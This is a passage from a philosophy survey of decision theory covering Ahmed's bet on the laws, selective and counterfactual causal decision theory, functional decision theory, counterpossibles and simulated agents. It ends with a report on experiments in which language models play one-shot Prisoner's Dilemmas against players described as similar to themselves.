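Fusco replies that the agent can start the two problems with the same credences and still have different ones when it acts. As in Damascus, its credences about its own choice can change while it deliberates, and the prizes affect how they change. In her example, you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would go. If you are 75% sure that you will stay, U(stay) is $7.50 and U(go) is $3.75. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation,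 you become surer of staying, and you stay. Fusco's version also permits going, because once you are on the bus you expect to find the $15.

If the same trip were part of a Newcomb problem, with a small extra prize in Secaucus, you would end up taking the bus from any starting point. Fusco argues that an agent could similarly become confident that it will raise its hand in the bet on the laws and lower it in the Newcomb problem. If Elga stipulates that the agent faces both problems at once, the prizes add up, and lowering no longer dominates if the bet on the laws is worth more than $1,000.

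Fusco is right that the proof concerns a single credence function, but a change in credences does not seem to be enough. With the past fixed, betting against D is at least as good as betting on D for *every* value of h, including the value the agent reaches once it is nearly certain that it will raise its hand. The agent can favour the bet on D only if its way of supposing an act lets the past vary in that problem, but in the Newcomb problem the past must stay fixed. Fusco says that her approach does not have to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, but the bet on the laws makes that question hard to avoid.

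### Deciding which outcomes count

Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce deny that an agent in Suzie's position has a decision to make. On Joyce's version, determinism is no threat to ordinary choices, but there is nothing left to decide when the states that fix the prizes also fix the act. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that this does not help when the states rule out only some of the acts. They describe a choice among three acts, here called X, Y and Z:

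| | The past rules out X | The past rules out Y | The past rules out Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts are possible in every state, so this is a real decision even by Joyce's standard. X can never yield the 100, because the agent would have to do X when the past rules X out. Ordinary CDT can still recommend X to an agent that is confident enough it will not do X.

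Sandgren and Williamson's repair, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has the agent discard, for each act, the states in which it knows the act would require a breach of the laws. The agent then scales up its credences in the remaining states until they add up to 1, and calculates U. When Suzie evaluates raising her hand, she keeps only the state in which F is false, so U is −$1. When she evaluates lowering it, she keeps only the state in which F is true, so U is $1. In the choice among three acts, X gets 0, while Y and Z each get 10.

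On this view, "If I raised my hand, I would win $10" may well be true, but it is no reason for Suzie to raise her hand, because trying to win the $10 would be futile. An agent that believes in determinism but does not know which outcomes would break the laws discards none of them, so it still takes both boxes when the predictor is fallible.

Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether an agent must be certain that an outcome would break the laws before it discards that outcome, or whether high credence or knowledge is enough. If it must be certain, an agent that is only 99% sure still follows CDT's original advice and takes a bet that it will almost certainly lose.

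Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, starts from the principle that an agent should stay certain, whatever act it supposes, of any fact that it is certain its decision does not affect. Suzie is certain that the laws link lowering her hand to F and raising it to the falsity of F, so she should not give up that link when she supposes either act. Kment then has the agent evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts, which include the past and the laws, leave that act possible. The result is a mixture of the two rules:

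Value of A = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

Here w is the agent's credence that the unaffected facts determine whether it does A, given that they leave A possible. V(A) is calculated assuming that they do determine whether it does A, and U(A) assuming that they do not.

For Suzie, w is 1, so she follows EDT and wins her dollar. Under the same assumptions as for Cantwell's theory of indicatives, Kment's formula also favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem once the agent's credence that its choice is determined exceeds about 0.002. This result is awkward for Kment, who rejects EDT because of Newcomb's problem. Sandgren and Williamson avoid it because their agent discards only particular outcomes that it knows to be unlawful.

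Gallow keeps both claims, that the laws would have held and that the universe would have begun in the same way, but rejects the logical principle that combines them. On that principle, if Q and R would each be true if you did A, then anything they jointly guarantee would be true too. Gallow instead evaluates subjunctives with causal models. Your choice doesn't influence whether a miracle happens or how the universe began, so a model that contains your choice and either of these facts holds that fact fixed. Under CDT, the agent should then bet on the state it is certain the universe began in, for $10 instead of $1, and should not bet on miracles.

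A drawback is that the subjunctives no longer describe a single way things would have gone, since they cannot all hold in any one possible world. It is also unclear whether the approach helps with Ahmed's original bet. F is a claim about the distant past, and if Suzie's choice does not influence it, raising her hand still looks $9 better. Gallow mentions an alternative by McNamara, on which causal subjunctives need not hold either the past or the laws fixed. On McNamara's theory, a person facing bets like this one would win by taking the bet that in fact wins.

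### Hedden's case for a counterfactual theory

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that "counterfactual decision theory", which asks what would happen if the agent acted, is different from causal decision theory (CDT) and better. He used three kinds of case, one of which is overdetermination, as when two rocks are thrown at a window.

In another kind of case, the agent values an act for itself. You like walks and cake. Before dinner, you can go for a walk or sit at home, and the cook has already made either cake or jelly for dessert. A walk does not cause itself, so Hedden concludes that CDT ignores its value. A theory that uses subjunctive conditionals counts that value, because you would certainly get a walk if you went for one. Gallow answers that CDT assigns values to outcomes, and that an outcome includes the act. If a walk and cake are worth 2 each and you give cake a credence of 0.5, U(walk)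 is 3 and U(sit) is 1.

Hedden's remaining case, about determinism, has the same prizes as Suzie's bet but replaces F with Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws, *whatever the laws are*, entail that she lowers her hand. Hedden argues that Suzie does not control Q, so CDT must recommend raising her hand, which is $9 better whether Q is true or false. He thinks a counterfactual theory recommends lowering it, whether the nearest worlds contain small miracles or different pasts.

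Gallow points out that Suzie cannot raise her hand while Q is true. In any world where she raises it, the laws of that world cannot entail that she lowers it. The $10 is therefore not a possible outcome, and raising does not dominate. If the past varies, CDT tells her to lower her hand. On the small-miracle reading, raising her hand always costs $1. Lowering it wins $1 if that is what she actually does. But if she actually raises her hand, it would take a miracle for her to lower it, so the laws would not entail that act, Q would be false, and she would lose $10. With c again her credence that she will lower her hand:

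U(lower) = c × $1 + (1 − c) × (−$10) = 11c − 10

U(raise) = −$1

Lowering is better only when c is above 9/11. Hedden's theory uses the same subjunctives, so it gives the same advice. He would reply that the laws of the miraculous world would include an exception for the miracle, which would make Q true. Gallow answers that Lewis counted only general regularities as laws, and a single exception is not one.

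Gallow also questions whether it follows from your having no control over the laws and none over the initial state that you have no control over Q, which is about both together. He imagines someone who sends two photons towards a filter and can choose how they are correlated. Each photon has a 50% chance of passing whatever the person does, but the chance that both pass is 41% with one setting and 9% with the other. The person has no control over whether the first photon passes or over whether the second does, but has some control over whether both do.

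Hedden prefers the theory that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed. Gallow shows that Lewis, Sobel and Joyce also stated their theories with subjunctives, and that Skyrms accepted such a formulation. According to Gallow, they called the theory "causal" so that people with different analyses of causal influence could share it. He seems to be right about this history.

### What carries over to programs

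A deterministic program's code and input fix its output, much as the laws and the past fix Suzie's act. To suppose that the program gave a different output, we can imagine a hardware fault, which corresponds to the small miracle, or different code or a different input. Which of these we imagine matters if a predictor ran the same code yesterday to decide whether to put a million dollars in a box. A fault today would not have affected yesterday's run, so on that supposition taking both boxes gets $1,000 more. If the code had been different, yesterday's run might have been different too, and a program that took one box would have found the million.

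Ahmed's bet can also be offered to a program, which makes it easy to arrange. F can be the claim that this code, given this input, outputs "lower". A bookmaker can check F by running a copy of the program beforehand, without knowing anything about 10 million BC. A program that maximizes U while holding F fixed outputs "raise" and loses $1 every time it plays.

The analogy fails in other respects. A hardware fault breaks no law of nature, and real chips occasionally fail, so the program cannot be certain that it will not collect the $10. If Selective Causal Decision Theory requires certainty before it discards an outcome, it does not protect the program from Ahmed's bet. Different code is also a less far-fetched supposition than a different early universe, since a programmer could have written something else. But that supposition is relevant to choosing which program to write, and the program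 has to choose which output to give.

The largest difference appears when we hold the code, the input and the working of the hardware fixed. Mathematics then determines the output, so the supposition that the output is different contradicts mathematics, and no miracle could make it true.

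## Agents that are simulated or copied

A programmer can start the same deterministic program twice, give both runs the same input, and have them play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes such a game between a person and her "psychological twin", and the same payoffs work for two runs of a program. Each run is designed to maximize only its own winnings, and neither run's move affects the other's.

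| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's move in place of the prediction. To compare its two moves, the agent has to suppose that it makes each one, which it can do in three ways.

Two runs of one program on the same input make the same move, barring a hardware fault, so an agent using the indicative assigns a probability of 1 to "if I cooperate, my copy will cooperate" and 0 to "if I defect, my copy will cooperate". V is $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating.

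On the causal reading of the subjunctive, the agent holds fixed whatever its move does not cause. "If I were to cooperate, my copy would cooperate" is then true exactly when the copy will in fact cooperate. If the agent has credence q that the copy will cooperate, U(cooperate) is q × $1,000,000 and U(defect) is $1,000 more, so CDT recommends defecting. Game theorists normally reason this way too. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by being the only one to change strategy. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, expresses this idea in the subjunctive by saying that the others would have made the same choices even if one player had chosen differently.

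The agent can also keep the subjunctive but let the output of the shared program vary. Both runs would cooperate if the program's output were "cooperate" and defect if it were "defect". "If I were to cooperate, my copy would cooperate" then has a probability of 1 again, and the agent should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in 1983 under the name "superrationality". He argued that players who know that they all reason perfectly can work out that they will all reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if everyone gives it.

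Letting the output vary can give different advice from the indicative when the runs are fallible. Suppose that each run has an independent 1% chance of a fault that reverses its move, and that the agent is 99.999% sure its program's output is "defect". If the agent finds itself cooperating, by far the most likely explanation is a fault in its own run, which is no evidence about the copy. The probability that the copy cooperates is about 0.01097 given that the agent cooperates, and 0.01 given that it defects. V is then about $10,969 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, so EDT recommends defecting. But if the program's output were "cooperate", the agent could expect about $990,000, compared with about $11,000 if it were "defect".

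### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares base functional decision theory (FDT) on supposing that a function has a different output. An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that other systems may also be computing. For each possible output, it considers what would happen if every system computing the function produced that output, and it chooses the one with the best results. It therefore cooperates with its copy. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because an accurate predictor must have a model of the same function.

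Two events are subjunctively dependent when they depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with calculators. Someone who sees one calculator give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 can infer that any other working calculator will give the same answer. This holds even if the two calculators are on opposite sides of the universe and were built by species that discovered arithmetic independently, so neither has to influence the other and they need no common cause.

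Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, the scribe would have written something different if the calculator had displayed something different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

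FDT and EDT disagree about correlations of this last kind. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from an honest and infallible predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. The predictor writes that it sent the letter because either the house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and she will not pay.

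Once she has the letter, "if I pay, I have no termites" is certain. V is −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so EDT recommends paying. If her decision function had a different output, she might not have received the letter, but whether she has termites would not change. FDT therefore recommends refusing. CDT also recommends refusing, because it holds fixed both the termites and the letter.

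FDT gives a different recommendation from EDT and CDT when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing it, will leave the $1,000 in the other. An agent that sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as EDT and CDT recommend. An agent that follows FDT reasons that if its function's output were "take both", the predictor would have foreseen this and the million would probably not be there, so it takes one box.

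In a more drastic example from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), you must take one of two boxes. You can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you and put the bomb in the left-hand box because the simulation took the right-hand one. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking the left-hand box, even though you will burn to death. Its reasoning is that if your decision function were to output "left", the simulation would also have taken the left-hand box and there would be no bomb.

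Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares this objection to a gambler's complaint about losing a bet at a trillion trillion to one. Someone disposed to take the left-hand box saves $100 in almost every case the setup can produce, which is a good reason to want that disposition before the predictor runs the simulation. MacAskill can agree, because he thinks the best disposition may lead to irrational acts, and the person looking at the bomb can choose only how to act.

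### Supposing what logic rules out

A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. So if an agent that follows FDT is going to cooperate, it can evaluate defecting only by supposing something impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent avoid counterpossibles by asking what would happen if it used a different function. This does not help, because the predictor examined the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would have to suppose that everything modelling its actual function behaves as if that function had given a different output, which is the same impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

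In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which is an ordinary possibility. But for copied programs, we would also need to know whether the copy would be the same kind of agent. The copy would not be if we hold fixed whatever the agent doesn't cause.

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and doubts that anyone has a workable account of impossible suppositions. He gives several reasons:

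- When mathematicians suppose something impossible, they usually want to derive a contradiction from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasons this way, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would lead it to conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it is full and that it contains a round square.
- An agent that supposes a false output presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic can entail that the output is not the one supposed, so the agent's revised credences break the laws of probability.
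- A function gives outputs for many problems. If we suppose that it gave a different output for this one, it is unclear whether its outputs for the others would stay the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people handle such suppositions well enough in practice. Mathematicians can reason about what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison only partly supports their answer. A mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true is using an indicative supposition, and an agent that has not yet worked out its own output could do the same. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want the agent to accept a subjunctive conditional about an act it has nearly ruled out. When it is almost certain it will take one box, they want it to still believe that if it took both, the opaque box would probably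 be empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other, more modest answer is that an agent needs to know only how things like predictions would change if its function had a different output. They assume that the agent already has a graph of these dependencies, as a causal theorist assumes a causal graph. They admit that nobody knows how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

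Demski agrees that the difficulty is serious but doubts that other theories can avoid it. An evidentialist program that can prove what it will do has trouble evaluating its other options, as the five-and-ten problem showed. Demski suspects that CDT has the same problem, since a causal theorist should be able to make decisions even in a purely mathematical universe. He also points to simplified models of agents that treat an act as possible if they cannot prove they won't do it. In these models a deterministic agent can have well-defined alternatives, though the models cover only special cases.

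Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares word their conditionals. When they write about what would happen "if" an agent took one box, they sometimes mean what would happen if its function had that output, which can be different. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people who would pay. FDT recommends refusing to pay because, if the agent's function had the output "refuse", the blackmailer would never have threatened the agent. But then the agent would have no threat to refuse. "If the agent refused, it would refuse" is trivially true in English, so FDT cannot be evaluating the supposition that the agent refuses. Schwarz recommends that FDT's defenders drop their claims about ordinary subjunctives. That would make the theory clearer, but it could then no longer rely on a natural reading of "if I were to cooperate".

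### When are two systems running the same computation?

FDT also requires a way to tell which systems are computing the agent's function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If it means the opposite, the two calculators are doing the same calculation. The physical processes do not settle which description is right.

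The problem gets worse if a physical process counts as computing every function we can map onto it. Part of the American economy might then happen to match the agent's decision function, so if the function's output were different, the economy would be different too. MacAskill thinks this would change the value of the agent's options in a way unrelated to its choice.

Demski accepts that an account with this consequence would be unsatisfactory. But he thinks anyone who regards minds as computations already needs facts about which computations are running, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. He is also willing to treat suppositions about a function's output as partly subjective, like the probabilities an agent uses to make a decision.

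Two runs of one program are the easiest case for FDT, because any interpretation that we apply to both in the same way will make their outputs match. The objection has more force against predictors, which need not run anything like the agent's program. MacAskill's example is a predictor that relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the usual argument for one-boxing does not depend on how the predictor works. Demski is content to take both boxes against some weak predictors. He adds that a Scottish upbringing might affect the reasoning of many Scots, so that if one had reasoned differently, some others would have too.

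Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs accounts of both similarity between algorithms and counterpossibles. They also find that it is not always clear what depends on the agent's function. In Egan's case of the button that kills all psychopaths, they suggest that being a psychopath consists partly in how one would act, so if Paul's function output "press", he would be a psychopath. On this model, he should not press the button. They mention that the case can be modeled in other ways, such as by treating psychopathy as a fixed condition that influences what Paul does.

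### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents rival decision theories as different operations on a single diagram. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph gives every variable another cause, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision is its decision rule.

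In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to its decision. Another runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor responds to what kind of agent it is dealing with. No arrow runs from the decision to the prediction. The theories use this graph as follows:

- **EDT** conditions on the decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
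- **CDT** intervenes on the decision. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction.
- **FDT** intervenes on the rule, which changes the decision and the prediction together.

Both runs of a copied program get their decision rules from the same source code, so we can imagine changing those rules in two ways. We can change the compiled program in one machine, which leaves the other machine as it was, or suppose that the source code compiles differently everywhere, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call the notion of causality behind the first change physical and the one behind the second logical, and they attribute the logical notion to FDT.

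FDT also differs from the usual forms of EDT and CDT in being "updateless". It chooses a rule for every possible observation and does not condition on what the agent has actually observed. This is why it takes one box even when it can see the million. Treating the two features separately produces six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copied program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
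| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that leaves the $1,000 whenever it sees the million wins an average of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for an agent that always takes both boxes.

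Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without supposing anything impossible, but it still defects against its copy. Only the case of the copied program requires the logical notion of causality. This difference may depend on how the predictor works, because the graph assumes that changing the agent's rule would change the prediction. If the predictor runs a separate copy of the program, a physical change to the agent's own rule would not change the prediction, and updateless CDT should take both boxes.

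The graphs also make the open problem for FDT more precise. A researcher could estimate the probabilities that CDT needs by finding many similar agents, assigning them acts at random in a way the predictor could not foresee, and recording what they win. But no such experiment could show what would happen if a piece of source code compiled differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet find out, even in principle, what FDT requires them to know.

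They suggest updateless EDT as a substitute, because it needs only the correlation between rules and winnings. It makes the same choices as FDT in all three problems in the table. It also seems to handle the termite letter correctly, since being the kind of person who pays is no evidence about termites before the letter arrives. If so, an evidentialist can get most of FDT's advice from ordinary conditional probabilities by conditioning on a rule instead of an act.

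### Could the agent be the simulation?

Some philosophers think that CDT itself recommends taking one box when the predictor works by simulation. Neal thinks that only such a predictor could be nearly perfect. Neal's argument relies on functionalism about consciousness, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulation is conscious and its experience is indistinguishable from the participant's, so someone facing the boxes cannot tell which of the two they are.

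If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the difference this makes for an agent that gives each possibility a credence of 0.5:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With these prizes, a credence of just over 0.001 in being the simulation is enough to favour taking one box. The argument uses the ordinary causal reading of "if I took one box, the million would be there". That conditional is true if the agent is the simulation, and otherwise depends on what is already in the box. FDT instead assumes that the agent settles its act and the prediction together.

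Neal does not extend this advice to every predictor. He describes predictors that could exist today, which rely on statistical patterns among participants and are accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. People facing such a predictor have no reason to think they might be simulations, and Neal argues that they should take both boxes. He also notes that choosing at random may be best if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

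The argument assumes that the simulated agent cannot tell that it is a simulation and that it cares about the money the real participant will receive. One comment on MacAskill's essay raises the second point about the bomb. A selfish agent could reason that if it is a simulation, it will cease to exist as soon as it chooses, so its choice matters to it only if it is real.

Cooper and colleagues offer a way to relax the assumption about consciousness. Perhaps whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing behaves. If so, an agent that knows a prediction will match its choice could treat the prediction as a copy of itself, even if the predictor simulates nothing. This would extend the argument to many more predictors, but it would also imply that an agent might be a prediction written in someone's notebook, which is hard to accept.

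They then ask whether suitable beliefs about self-location could always make CDT agree with the policy that the agent would choose to commit to beforehand. The answer depends on how the agent divides its credence among its possible copies. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only one box. The predictor is then right 75% of the time.

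There is one copy of the agent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once or twice, without remembering any earlier awakening. "Halfers" keep a credence of 1/2 in heads, which gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" give each of the three possible copies equal weight, so the chance is 1/3.

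With the usual prizes, both views favour one box. They can differ if the transparent box holds $400,000. Committing to one box is then worth $750,000 on average, and committing to both is worth $650,000.

| | Chance of being the simulation | U(one box) − U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/4 | $250,000 − $300,000 = −$50,000 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | $333,333 − $266,667 = $66,667 |

A thirder who follows CDT takes one box, which is also the best policy to commit to in advance, but a halfer takes both. The thirder's figure of $66,667 agrees with the advance comparison because multiplying it by the expected number of copies, 1.5, gives $100,000, the difference in value between the two commitments.

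Cooper and colleagues extend this method to agents that are only loosely similar. Suppose your twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ when you cooperate with probability p. You can model the twin as running three simulations of you, then doing what most of them do with probability 5/6, and otherwise doing the opposite. For more complicated kinds of similarity, they use a series of increasingly accurate models, or a rule for self-locating beliefs that needs no simulations. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best advance policy is among those CDT permits, though CDT may permit others too. Their methods fail if a tiny change in the agent's policy could produce a sudden jump in the other's behaviour.

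The two runs of a program also cannot tell which run they are, but this alone does not lead CDT to recommend cooperating. If each run wants money for itself, whichever run it is, defecting gets it $1,000 more. Suppose instead that both runs want the first run to do well. A run that cooperates costs the first run $1,000 if it is the first run itself, and gains the first run $1,000,000 if it is the second. If its credence in being the first is 0.5, U is $499,500 higher for cooperating than for defecting, as in Newcomb's problem. Neal holds that CDT correctly recommends defecting in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player wants only their own reward.

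Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. Cooperating increases the combined winnings by $999,000 whatever the copy does, so CDT would recommend it if each run valued the copy's winnings as much as its own.

### Language models that play against similar models

Exact copies are common among AI systems, since many agents run on the same language model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests how models respond to information about similarity. In the main experiment, nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers gave each model a score for its similarity to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and collected ten decisions at each level. These scores were not based on any measurement.

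When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores then had very different effects:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, but its cooperation fell back to 0% at higher scores.
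- GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every level and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The researchers also had another language model look for 17 kinds of justification in the models' written reasoning. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of the texts. Appeals to the players' joint welfare were rare, so the models seem to have cooperated mainly because they expected to gain from it. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose move it could not control, as a causal theorist would.

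Some models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. Their advice then depends on what they expect the other player to do in the remaining cases. In Fourny's version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let b be the score as a fraction. If the other player always defects in the remaining cases, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 0.5. If the other player makes the opposite move instead, defecting is worth 3 − 2b, and cooperating is better only when b is above 0.75. The researchers found examples of both assumptions, though the first was more common.

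Someone following EDT would use the score this way, but the same calculation fits FDT if the score measures how likely the two players are to be running the same computation. A backtracking subjunctive would give the same answer. So if a model cooperates with a similar player, that is evidence against the causal reading, but it doesn't show which of the alternatives the model relies on. The model's written reasoning may not show this either, because a model can repeat a familiar argument about superrationality even if something else determines its move.

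Other results suggest that some models were not reasoning carefully about dependence. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt stated that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as measuring difference instead of similarity. In later experiments, the researchers calculated scores from the models' answers to existing benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark made little difference. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores based on random noise.

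The paper also cites other recent tests. In one from 2026, cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model. Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably, and Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. If this trend holds, results from small models may underestimate how readily larger ones would cooperate with their copies.

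The termite letter would be a better test of whether a model follows EDT or FDT, because the two theories disagree about it. To test whether grammar matters, researchers could give a model the same dilemma with "if you cooperate, your copy will" in one prompt and "if you were to cooperate, your copy would" in another. A change in its choices would show that the wording affects the model, but researchers would still need to find out whether the model had held the copy's move fixed in the second prompt.
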